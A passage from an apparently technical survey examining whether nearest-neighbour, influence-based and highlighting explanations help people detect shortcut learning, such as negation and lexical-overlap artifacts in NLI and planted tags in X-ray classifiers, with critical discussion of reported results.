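In the second case that Rajani and colleagues describe, a training method may have strengthened a shortcut. In the hypothesis, one man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not, and the correct label is neutral. BERT predicted this label correctly after training on the original pairs. Three of the example's four nearest neighbours were neutral, and none contained "not".

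After training with the counterfactual revisions, BERT predicted contradiction. All four nearest neighbours now had "not" in the hypothesis, and three were labelled contradiction. In one, the premise describes a girl dancing in a parade, and the hypothesis describes her sitting at home, not celebrating. LIME gave "not" the highest weight in the new prediction.

A high weight on "not" isn't suspicious by itself, because a model that ignored negation would fail at NLI. Negating a hypothesis that follows from the premise turns an entailment into a contradiction, and the "not" in these neighbours usually does negate something in the premise. A single LIME result can't show whether BERT also predicts contradiction when "not" appears but the sentences don't conflict, so we need to look at many such pairs.

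Rajani and colleagues report that "not" occurs about 37% of the time in the original training split and 60% of the time in the augmented one, but they don't say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all pairs, about 5,000 of the 8,330 augmented pairs would contain the word. That seems too many, because Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found only 200 examples in this dataset in which the edit changed a negation. The percentages may instead refer to a subset, such as the pairs with "not" that are contradictions.

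A word can become more common without becoming a better predictor. If 60% of the pairs with each label contained "not", the word would carry no information about the label. We therefore need to know what share of the pairs with "not" are contradictions.

The second figure is more useful. BERT's accuracy on entailments that contain negation was 10% lower after training with the augmented data than with the original pairs. A link between "not" and contradiction gives the wrong answer on these pairs, so we would expect accuracy to fall if the link had become stronger. The result would be more convincing if we also knew the number of pairs and the change in accuracy on entailments without negation. If accuracy on those had also fallen by 10%, negation would not be the reason.

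Negation was already linked to contradiction in SNLI. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) found that 58.4% of SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Because the labels are equally common, this means that negation occurs about 2.8 times as often in contradictions as in other pairs. The augmentation is therefore better described as strengthening the negation artifact, although Rajani and colleagues describe it as introducing artifacts that were absent from the original dataset.

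### Other evidence on counterfactual augmentation

Two other groups tested the counterfactual data without using neighbours, and both found the same problem with negation. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the full augmented set of about 8,300 pairs, on ordinary SNLI samples of the same size, and on the roughly 1,700 original pairs. They tested the models on challenge pairs from Naik and colleagues (2018), who had added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI validation set. The phrase adds a negation word without changing the correct label.

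The model trained on the augmented set did worse on these pairs than the other two. The augmented set contains all the original pairs plus about 6,600 revisions, so a shortage of data can't explain why this model was less accurate than the one trained on the original pairs alone.

Joshi and He found that adding the revisions to the training data raised the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word. They also trained RoBERTa on counterfactual data and on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data, with five random seeds. On pairs with the added phrase "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6% after training on counterfactual data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. On natural MNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions, the figures were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. The MNLI result matters more for practical use because few people write the added phrase.

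Together, these results are good evidence for what Rajani and colleagues inferred from the neighbours of one misclassified pair. They don't show that the neighbours were needed to find the association with negation. Researchers had known since at least 2018 that negation was an artifact in SNLI, and anyone who knows this will notice "not" in a list of neighbours. The association with colours remains a hypothesis that no comparable test has confirmed.

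Joshi and He attribute the problem to crowdworkers changing only some of the features that matter. Suppose the premise is about two children eating pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "drinking something". Every word except the verb appears once with each label. A simple word-counting model trained on this pair would give weight only to the verb, and would miss the contradiction if the hypothesis contained "three children" instead. Similarly, if workers often turn an entailment into a contradiction by adding "not", that word becomes the only difference between the two labels.

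They first worked this out for a linear model with some features that truly determine the label and others that are spurious. Editing all the true features removes the model's reliance on the spurious ones. But if the edits cover only some of the true features, the rest look spurious too, because they stay the same when the label changes. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the true features have a total signal of one. Under these assumptions, adding the edited examples to the training data makes the model worse if the edited features carry less than about 77% of that signal.

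RoBERTa behaved similarly. After training on pairs in which workers had only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on test pairs of the same kind but 55.0% on pairs in which the edit changed a negation. When trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data, it scored 74.9% and 69.3% on these two test sets.

Rajani and colleagues write that counterfactual augmentation reduces the effect of the lexical overlap shortcut, but Joshi and He found that it made the imbalance in the data worse. Among pairs whose premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, the share of entailments was higher in the augmented data than in the original. Models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the non-entailment half of HANS. Huang and colleagues also found HANS too hard for their models, which scored below 3%.

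The revisions also didn't help much on ordinary text from other sources. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the augmented set were about as accurate on MNLI as models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs, and more accurate than models trained on the original pairs alone. One likely reason is that minimal edits repeat most of the wording, so the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct phrases of two to four words as the ordinary set. Joshi and He found a benefit only with fewer than 2,000 training examples.

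### Known artifacts in other NLI models

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbours to measure the importance of words instead of showing the neighbours to a reader. They applied Papernot and McDaniel's method to text, with 75 neighbours at each layer. Conformity is the share of neighbours whose label matches the prediction. They measured a word's importance by deleting it and calculating how far conformity fell. The usual test measures the fall in the network's own confidence instead.

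They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, on SNLI. For each word that *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* had identified as one of the strongest artifacts, they averaged the word's importance rank over the validation pairs that contained it. An average rank of 1 means the word was always the most important.

| Word | Label it predicts | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
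|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cat | Contradiction | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| competition | Neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| animal | Entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| outdoors | Entailment | 2.93 | 3.26 |

Conformity ranked the artifacts higher in almost every case, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that it is better at revealing a model's biases. This follows only if the model relied on these words as heavily as the conformity ranks imply, and the researchers didn't test that separately. "Nobody" and "no" also often change the correct label, so they should be important to a model without any shortcut too.

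Wallace and colleagues found no neighbours that people could interpret for SNLI or for film reviews, although Papernot and McDaniel had found some for images. This conflicts with Rajani and colleagues' results on SNLI. BERT may produce more meaningful neighbours than an LSTM, or Rajani and colleagues may have printed unusually clear cases. Neither SNLI paper reports the share of neighbour lists in which a reader could find a pattern.

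One of Wallace and colleagues' examples also suggests that the colour association, if it exists, isn't common to all models trained on SNLI. The premise mentions a man in a blue shirt, and the hypothesis says he is wearing a black shirt. The LSTM predicted entailment despite the contradictory colours, and the most important word was "wearing". BERT, in contrast, supposedly predicted contradiction because of colours.

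*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* looks for artifacts in influential training examples instead of similar ones. Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs with two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and estimated the influence of each pair on predictions for 30 HANS examples. One of these asks whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most supported BERT's answer were about other subjects but, like this example, had a high overlap between premise and hypothesis. In one pair, both sentences were "Because you're having fun."

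Han and colleagues also measured this pattern over the whole training set. They fitted a curve relating each training pair's influence to its lexical overlap. The curve's quadratic coefficient is positive if overlap is highest among the most influential pairs, whether they support or oppose the prediction, and close to zero if overlap is unrelated to influence. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for the HANS examples and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, which suggests that overlap mattered much less on ordinary text.

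The researchers then added "not" to the hypotheses of the HANS entailments, which turned them into non-entailments. The average coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. This is useful evidence because they changed the input and predicted how the retrieved examples should change.

However, the coefficient for overlap was almost the same when BERT predicted entailment (0.00328) as when it predicted non-entailment (0.00330), so high overlap among the influential examples didn't indicate whether BERT would give the answer the shortcut suggests. Han and colleagues conclude that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for showing that the model exploited it. The same caution should apply to nearest neighbours, whose link to the prediction is less direct.

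Their work also gives a reason not to assume that word weights will agree with the evidence from training examples. As expected, in sentiment analysis, deleting the word that most supported the prediction changed the list of influential examples more than deleting the word that most opposed it. In NLI the result was the reverse. Only 33% of the most influential examples stayed the same after they deleted the most opposing word, compared with 46% after they deleted the most supporting word. These weights came from gradients rather than LIME, but both methods are limited by scoring each word separately. Rajani and colleagues show two cases in which LIME agreed with the neighbours, but they don't say how often it disagreed.

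### Label errors that look like shortcuts

A mislabelled test input can mislead someone looking for shortcuts. The network may have classified the input correctly, in which case they will be searching the neighbours for the cause of a mistake that never happened. They will often find an apparent shortcut anyway, because any four neighbours are likely to have something in common.

Mislabelled neighbours cause a different problem. Rajani and colleagues list one training pair as possibly mislabelled. Its premise is about a man in a white shirt at a stand surrounded by drinks and lemons, and its hypothesis is that he is selling food. The pair is labelled contradiction, although neutral would fit better. In a list of neighbours, it would look like further evidence that colours go with contradiction. The right response would be to correct the label, since changing how the model treats colours would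 not help.

Label errors can also hide a pattern. In the negation case, the closest neighbour is clearly mislabelled as entailment. Its premise describes people looking through microscopes, and its hypothesis says that they are not looking. The wrong label seems to count against a link between "not" and contradiction, so it is worth checking the neighbours' labels before guessing at a pattern.

Rajani and colleagues tested whether neighbours can help find such errors. They gave wrong labels to about 167 (10%) of the 1,666 original training pairs and trained BERT on the result. For each validation pair, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the single nearest training pair. If the two differed, they marked that training pair as possibly mislabelled.

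Averaged over three random seeds, precision was 0.84 and recall was 0.73, which gives an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 0.78. The method marked roughly 145 training pairs, and about 122 of them were among the 167 with wrong labels. A person could find almost three quarters of the errors by checking less than 9% of the training set. The method can only find a mislabelled pair if that pair is the nearest neighbour of a validation pair, which may explain some of the errors it missed.

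As a baseline, they ranked the training pairs by their training loss, expecting wrong labels to be hard for a network to fit. A person using this ranking would have to check about 65% of the training set, or nearly 1,100 pairs, to find the same share of errors. The neighbours did far better, but against a surprisingly weak baseline. Checking a random 65% of the pairs would find about 65% of the errors, so ranking by loss was only slightly better than choosing at random.

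It is not clear why the baseline did so badly. The neighbour method marks a training pair when its label differs from the one BERT predicts for a nearby validation pair. If the two vectors are close, BERT should usually predict the same label for both, so the training pair's loss should be high and the baseline should rank it near the top. If BERT had instead memorised the wrong labels, the loss would be low, but the vectors of the mislabelled pairs should also have moved towards the wrong class, where the neighbour method would struggle to detect them. Measuring the loss early in training, before BERT had time to memorise wrong labels, would have been a fairer comparison.

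Real label errors are probably harder to find than random ones. Annotators tend to disagree about borderline pairs, whereas a random change can label an obvious entailment as a contradiction. Rajani and colleagues also applied the method to the augmented SNLI data, where nobody knows the true number of errors. They printed a random sample of eight marked pairs and noted that some have correct labels, but didn't estimate the precision.

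## Tests with planted shortcuts and human users

Nobody knows whether colours caused BERT's mistake about the man's feet, so that case can't show whether the neighbours pointed to the right cause. Case studies also usually cover only apparent successes. Researchers can address both problems by planting a shortcut. They add a pattern, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray, to the training examples of one class and check that the trained network relies on it. They also train a second network that doesn't rely on the pattern. A good explanation method should point to a problem in the first network but not in the second, so researchers can count both missed shortcuts and false alarms.

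The result also depends on whether the user already suspects the shortcut. A user who suspects the tag can look up the neighbours of a tagged X-ray and count the tags among them, but one who doesn't may never choose a tagged X-ray, or may see several tags without realizing they matter. Negation was already a known artifact in SNLI, so it was easier to find among the neighbours than an unsuspected shortcut would have been.

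### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three patterns (a hospital's tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. For the hand X-rays, the network had to sort patients into five age groups, and the planted pattern marked the pre-puberty group.

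They measured a network's reliance on a pattern with a spurious score. If $j$ is the marked class, the score is

$$P(\text{prediction with the pattern} = j \mid \text{prediction without it} \neq j)$$

If a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag switches 180 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the patterns, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every pattern and class.

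They then tested whether three kinds of explanation could be used to distinguish the networks. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that affected the prediction. Concept activation measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third method ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on the prediction.

Heat maps highlighted the tag and the stripes but also produced false alarms. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, and still 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it. For the blur, average similarity was at most 0.21, even for networks that relied on the blur.

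For all three planted patterns, when the test image contained the pattern, more of the top images in the training-example ranking also contained it for the spurious networks than for the normal ones. When the test image lacked the pattern, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two kinds of network.

That second comparison used Hanawa and colleagues' same-class test, which counts how many top-ranked examples share the test image's true class. The test does not measure what the images show, so two lists could get the same score even if one was full of tagged images. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the lists were alike.

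The same-class score was higher in the spurious networks when the test image contained the pattern. If all the pre-puberty training images have a tag, a tagged pre-puberty test image resembles them more, so more of them will rank near the top. A high score can therefore result from the shortcut, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this can give a developer false confidence.

The top-ranked examples for an untagged test image will probably not reveal the tag. They might if they included pre-puberty images, but a network that relies on the tag will tend to assign untagged pre-puberty images to other age groups, and the examples that support those predictions will mostly be untagged too.

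### Whether people rejected the faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants assessed a model that classified dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious patterns. The table gives the median ratings.

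| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With training examples, the median was 3 in all four conditions. Among people who weren't told about spurious patterns, this was lower than the median of 4 for predictions alone, for both the normal and the faulty model. The examples seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell a faulty model from a normal one.

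Only one group clearly rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. These participants knew about the possible patterns and saw scores for concepts. Someone has to define those concepts in advance, so this approach is useful only for confirming suspicions people already have.

Small differences in this table mean little. Participants who knew about spurious patterns but saw only predictions, without explanations, still rated the spurious model higher than the normal one. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, and two groups with the same median can have quite different ratings.

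### How far the analogy with neighbours holds

Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images with influence functions, so their results apply to nearest neighbours only by analogy. They computed influence on a logistic regression trained to imitate the network, which makes the analogy closer than if they had used the network itself. To train the regression, they collected each training image's activations from all layers and compressed them to 1,000 numbers. The regression's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

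In a linear model like this, similarity is a large part of what the method measures. Its rankings also had an average correlation of 0.88 with those from representer points and 0.76 with those from TracIn, two methods that combine similarity and error in related ways. However, none of these comparisons included plain nearest neighbours, and for BERT, similarity rankings had agreed only modestly with gradient rankings.

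I think the finding that the query must contain the shortcut does carry over. If an X-ray has no tag, nothing would make a similarity lookup rank tagged training images higher, as RepSim's results with planted triggers suggest.

The ratings are harder to apply to nearest neighbours. Neighbours may look more like the query than influential images do, which could help people notice a shared pattern, but that would need a separate test.

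### Patterns that a classifier detects and people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. They criticised the earlier measures for being hard to interpret and for using different units for different kinds of explanation. In one check, a made-up explainer that always highlighted the right region scored 0.991 on the measure for unknown shortcuts, while one that produced only noise scored 0.996.

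Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious network. For each planted pattern, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance.

The images were simple computer-generated shapes from two datasets, and the planted patterns were a small square, a stripe and random noise. Cardozo and colleagues tested explanations by training examples, but they chose the examples with a version of TracIn rather than by nearest neighbours. The last column covers only images that lacked the pattern and came from classes the pattern didn't mark.

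| Dataset and pattern | Heat maps, all images | Training examples, all images | Training examples, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.860 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.829 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.707 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.000 | 0.675 | 0.615 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.844 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.645 |

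Every score is above chance, even for the unrelated images. This is good evidence that training examples can contain information about a shortcut even when the query doesn't contain it. In a simpler trial with made-up explanations, randomly chosen training images scored only 0.515, so the classifier needed more than arbitrary training images.

A developer could also combine many explanations. If each led to the right answer 61.5% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 would be right about 88% of the time. But explanations of the same network probably lead to similar errors, so the gain would be smaller.

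The weakness of this reply is that the classifier learned from 140 networks that its creators had already sorted into spurious and normal, an advantage no developer has. These networks all had the same planted pattern, so the classifier had trained on examples of the pattern even though nobody had named it. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would have been closer to searching for an unknown shortcut.

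Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't perceive the differences the classifier uses. Their results are therefore compatible with the user study and are a reason to look for ways to make those differences visible.

### Highlighting the words that matter in retrieved examples

Highlighting the relevant parts of each retrieved example can make a shortcut visible. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who had shown by swapping ratings that a sentiment model used the scores in film reviews, developed a method for this called training-feature attribution. It retrieves training examples for a prediction, then calculates how sensitive each example's similarity or influence score is to each of its words. Users can read the examples with the important words highlighted, or see a list of the words that most often rank highest.

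They compared a version that retrieves examples by Euclidean distance with one that uses relative influence, a variant of influence functions. On 100 film reviews that each contained a rating, they tested whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the five words the method ranked highest. For HANS, they took pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment and checked whether the highest-ranked word in a retrieved MNLI example appeared in both the example's premise and its hypothesis, which would point to lexical overlap.

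| Method | Ratings found | Overlapping word ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Highlighting words in the test input only | 64–78% | Not applicable |
| Influential examples without highlighting | 0% | 32.0% |
| Similar examples with highlighting | 53–99% | 72–81% |
| Influential examples with highlighting | 48–98% | 38–40% |

The ranges cover different ways of choosing the words. Similar examples were much better at exposing overlap, while neither kind of retrieval was consistently better for ratings. A single word can reveal a rating, but overlap is a relation between two sentences. Highlighting the test input can't show overlap because every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in the premise.

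These tests again used inputs that contained the shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest challenge for their procedure is building a suitable set of difficult examples.

They also looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. In a hate-speech dataset, they read the influential examples for misclassified tweets and found nothing obviously wrong, but the method's word list included an exclamation mark, the @ sign and the word "white". Masking "white" changed the prediction for 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. Masking the exclamation mark had a smaller effect, at 7.6%.

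Reading the influential examples was more productive for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For test questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the retrieved training questions had the same form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues then replaced "the same as" with "different from" in the test questions. This should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed. So people can sometimes find an unsuspected pattern by reading retrieved examples, at least if they are researchers who can run a follow-up test.

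To plant shortcuts for their user study, the researchers altered film reviews so that certain adjectives, first names or pronouns predicted the sentiment in the training set but not in the test set. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models each completed three tasks, each with a different type of shortcut and a different explanation method. In each task they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could type in their own text to see how the model responded.

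| Explanation | Shortcuts identified | Inputs tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential examples with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Participants who saw only the training examples mostly gave up early, even though they knew that a shortcut existed and that it involved specific words. Participants who saw the same kind of examples with highlighting did best, but they still missed more than half of the shortcuts.

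Nine people are too few for precise estimates, and the study used influential examples rather than nearest neighbours. Film reviews are also much longer than SNLI pairs, and a reader might spot a pattern more easily in four short sentence pairs than in several long reviews.

### Judging a prediction is a different task

People often find nearest training examples useful, but usually for judging whether a single prediction is right. Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with photographs from ImageNet and a harder set of dog breeds. 320 lay participants and 11 experts saw an image, the network's top answer and an explanation, then decided whether the answer was correct. The images included both ordinary ones and ones produced by perturbation attacks.

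Heat maps were no more effective than showing people the three nearest training images. For the dog breeds, heat maps made the combined decisions of people and network less accurate than the network's decisions alone. Nguyen also found that automatic scores for heat maps correlated poorly with how well people did with them. This is a reason not to rely on automatic tests of nearest-neighbour explanations either.

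A later study from the same group suggests that plain neighbours can be improved on. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built classifiers that match parts of the input with parts of example images. Like highlighted words, the matched parts show people where to look. In a large study on ImageNet and a dataset of bird species, people found these explanations more useful than kNN explanations and rejected the network's wrong answers more accurately with them than with any other method tested.

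None of this shows that neighbours help people find shortcuts. A person can judge whether a dog is a boxer by comparing it with three known boxers, but to find a shortcut they have to notice something that the training images share but that has nothing to do with being a boxer. A network can also reach the right answer by using a shortcut. If it correctly classifies a tagged X-ray because of the tag, the neighbours will be other pre-puberty X-rays, and a person who judges the prediction correct will be right but will have learned nothing about the tag.

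### When only a few examples teach the shortcut

The planted patterns above marked a whole class, but a network can also learn a shortcut from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, mention a classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and which became more likely to predict "Tony Blair" for any image with a pink background.

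To test how few examples are enough to create a spurious association, they added a pattern to between one and several thousand training images of one class. They used three image datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their version of the spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise spread across the image, the score rose significantly with just one to three altered images in all six combinations of dataset and class they examined. Small patterns in one corner generally produced lower scores.

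They also tested natural backgrounds by removing every training image with a certain background, such as autumn scenery, then putting back some images of a single class with that background. In five of nine trials, putting back only ten images made the networks significantly more likely to assign other objects with the same background to that class.

Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed in the planted-pattern experiments. On CIFAR-10, for example, it ranged from 87.6% to 89.3% across all the networks. A developer who ran only ordinary tests would therefore have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

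Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a neighbour lookup would retrieve the altered images, but we can estimate roughly when it should. Suppose three of the 6,000 training images in a class carry the pattern, and a lookup returns 16 neighbours from that class. If the query lacks the pattern, the pattern doesn't make the altered images more likely to be retrieved. Even if every image were equally likely to appear, the list would include at least one of the three less than 1% of the time.

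If the query carries the pattern, the result depends on how much of the distance between vectors comes from the pattern. Let $s^2$ be the squared distance the pattern adds between an image with it and one without it. Suppose the squared distances from the query to the unaltered images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 100. The 16th closest of 6,000 images is then about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, at a squared distance of about 1,220. An altered image that is otherwise typical of its class is at $1{,}500 - s^2$, so it appears in the list only if $s^2$ is above about 280, nearly a fifth of the average squared distance.

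A network could rely on the pattern without meeting this condition, because its final weights might be very sensitive to a direction that contributes little to the distance. Even if all three altered images appeared among the 16 neighbours, the other 13 would lack the pattern, so a person would have to notice what the three had in common.

The developer also needs a query that contains the pattern. If the pattern appears in three of 60,000 training images and is equally rare in the test data, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 60% chance of containing no examples of it. Inspecting neighbours is therefore much better suited to common shortcuts than to rare ones.

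### Testing proposed shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model, rather than a person, to look for surface patterns that might be shortcuts. The model reads batches of training texts without their labels and writes each pattern it proposes as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for negation words in the hypothesis.

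The system then removes duplicates and repairs faulty code. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the training data. On 5,000 examples from MNLI, these steps reduced 625 proposals to ten.

The last step tests whether the classifier uses each pattern. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls significantly and by more than three percentage points on average, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses.

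The system confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of these patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
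| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

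Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The claim is true in general, but this row supports it only weakly. The fall in BERT's probability was almost as large as for negation words, but it was not statistically significant, with only 27 edited pairs compared with 421 for negation. I would treat this pattern as undecided.

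Their results for sentiment analysis are better evidence that the intervention filters out mere correlations. The system found ten patterns in each of two review datasets, mostly words such as "excellent" and "terrible". It could test 13 of the 20, and confirmed none. This is the result we want, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The result also suggests that the edits don't lower a classifier's confidence just by changing the text.

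The edits are imperfect. When people checked 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Removing one pattern can also change other things in the sentence, and the system often removed several patterns at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured fall as an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution.

They then used the confirmed patterns to reduce the classifiers' reliance on shortcuts. In the most successful version for HANS, they trained BERT together with a small model whose only input was the patterns, and gave different weights to examples with and without each pattern. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 4.08 points from 74.5%.

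They also tested the system on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, each defined by a label and an identity that the comment mentions. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups built from the patterns raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier work had reached with hand-labelled groups. Single-word patterns put through the same statistical checks gave 68.2%. With another training method, single words did better than the language model's more complex patterns.

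UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, so it misses many shortcuts involving topic, style or meaning. A nearest-neighbour lookup doesn't have this limit. It also uses the classifier's own representations, whereas the language model in UNMASK generates its proposals without using the classifier. To combine the two methods, a person could turn a pattern suspected from the neighbours, such as colour words, into a rule and test it with the same kind of edits.

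## Robustness when neighbours decide the prediction

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained their classifiers to reduce the effect of shortcuts. A developer can also keep the network's weights and change only the rule that turns a vector into a prediction. Rajani and colleagues did this with backoff, which uses the neighbours' vote when the network's confidence is low. Papernot and McDaniel did it with DkNN, which uses the votes of neighbours from all layers for every input. Backoff produced mostly small gains on adversarial test sets. DkNN produced large gains against some perturbation attacks, but later attacks that targeted the neighbours removed most of those gains.

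### Backoff on SNLI, ANLI and HANS

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The models tested on HANS were the ones fine-tuned on ANLI.

| Test set | Test pairs | BERT | BERT with backoff | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with backoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original pairs | 9,824 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SNLI with counterfactual revisions | 2,000 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| ANLI | 3,200 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
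| HANS | 20,000 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

Backoff never lowered accuracy, but the only gain above 1.5 points was RoBERTa's on ANLI. On the augmented SNLI data, each model gained half a point, or ten more correct answers out of 2,000, although Rajani and colleagues write that backoff improves accuracy by "big margins" on both that data and ANLI.

A gain of ten answers could easily be chance. If backoff corrected 60 answers and spoiled 50, the standard deviation of the difference would be about $\sqrt{110}$, or 10.5. RoBERTa's gain on ANLI is about 112 answers. Even if backoff had corrected or spoiled half of the 3,200 answers, the standard deviation would be only 40, so the choice of test pairs can't explain this gain. BERT's gain of about 42 answers is less certain, because it exceeds two standard deviations only if backoff corrected or spoiled fewer than about 430 answers.

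This calculation does not account for randomness in training, and another fine-tuning run might have produced a different gain. The main text does not report how much these results varied across random seeds, although Rajani and colleagues averaged their removal test and their search for label errors over three seeds.

The small gain on the augmented data also matters for their suggested explanation, that a neighbour vote could help when a small edit changes the correct label but not the model's prediction. The counterfactual revisions are edits of this kind, so the augmented test set is the most direct test of the idea.

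With thresholds of about 0.95 on ANLI, the neighbours' vote could replace even fairly confident answers. To tell whether the neighbours helped mainly with uncertain cases, we would need to know how many answers the vote replaced and how accurate it was on its own. RoBERTa started 2.8 points behind BERT and ended 0.6 points behind. It may have gained more because its vectors contained useful information that its last linear layer had not learned to use. Training a new linear classifier on the same vectors would show whether the gain required neighbours.

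Rajani and colleagues tuned the thresholds on validation pairs from the same adversarial datasets. A low enough threshold turns the vote off, so the best setting can't do worse than the network alone on the validation pairs. For HANS, they tuned on 10,000 pairs and tested on 20,000 others generated from the same templates. A developer who doesn't yet know which shortcut a network has learned can't build such a validation set. These results are therefore evidence about known weaknesses, and a threshold tuned on ordinary data might do worse.

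Low confidence may also be a poor sign that a network is using a shortcut, because a pattern that predicted the label well in training tends to make the network confident even when the pattern is misleading. Rajani and colleagues propose other triggers, such as colour words or high lexical overlap, but tested only low confidence.

### How backoff changed BERT's answers on HANS

BERT's overall accuracy on HANS didn't change, but its accuracy on the harder half, where the correct answer is "non-entailment", did.

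| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.3 | 30.6 | 18.2 | 24.0 |
| BERT with backoff | 25.4 | 30.6 | 24.6 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 78.7 | 79.6 | 52.7 | 70.3 |
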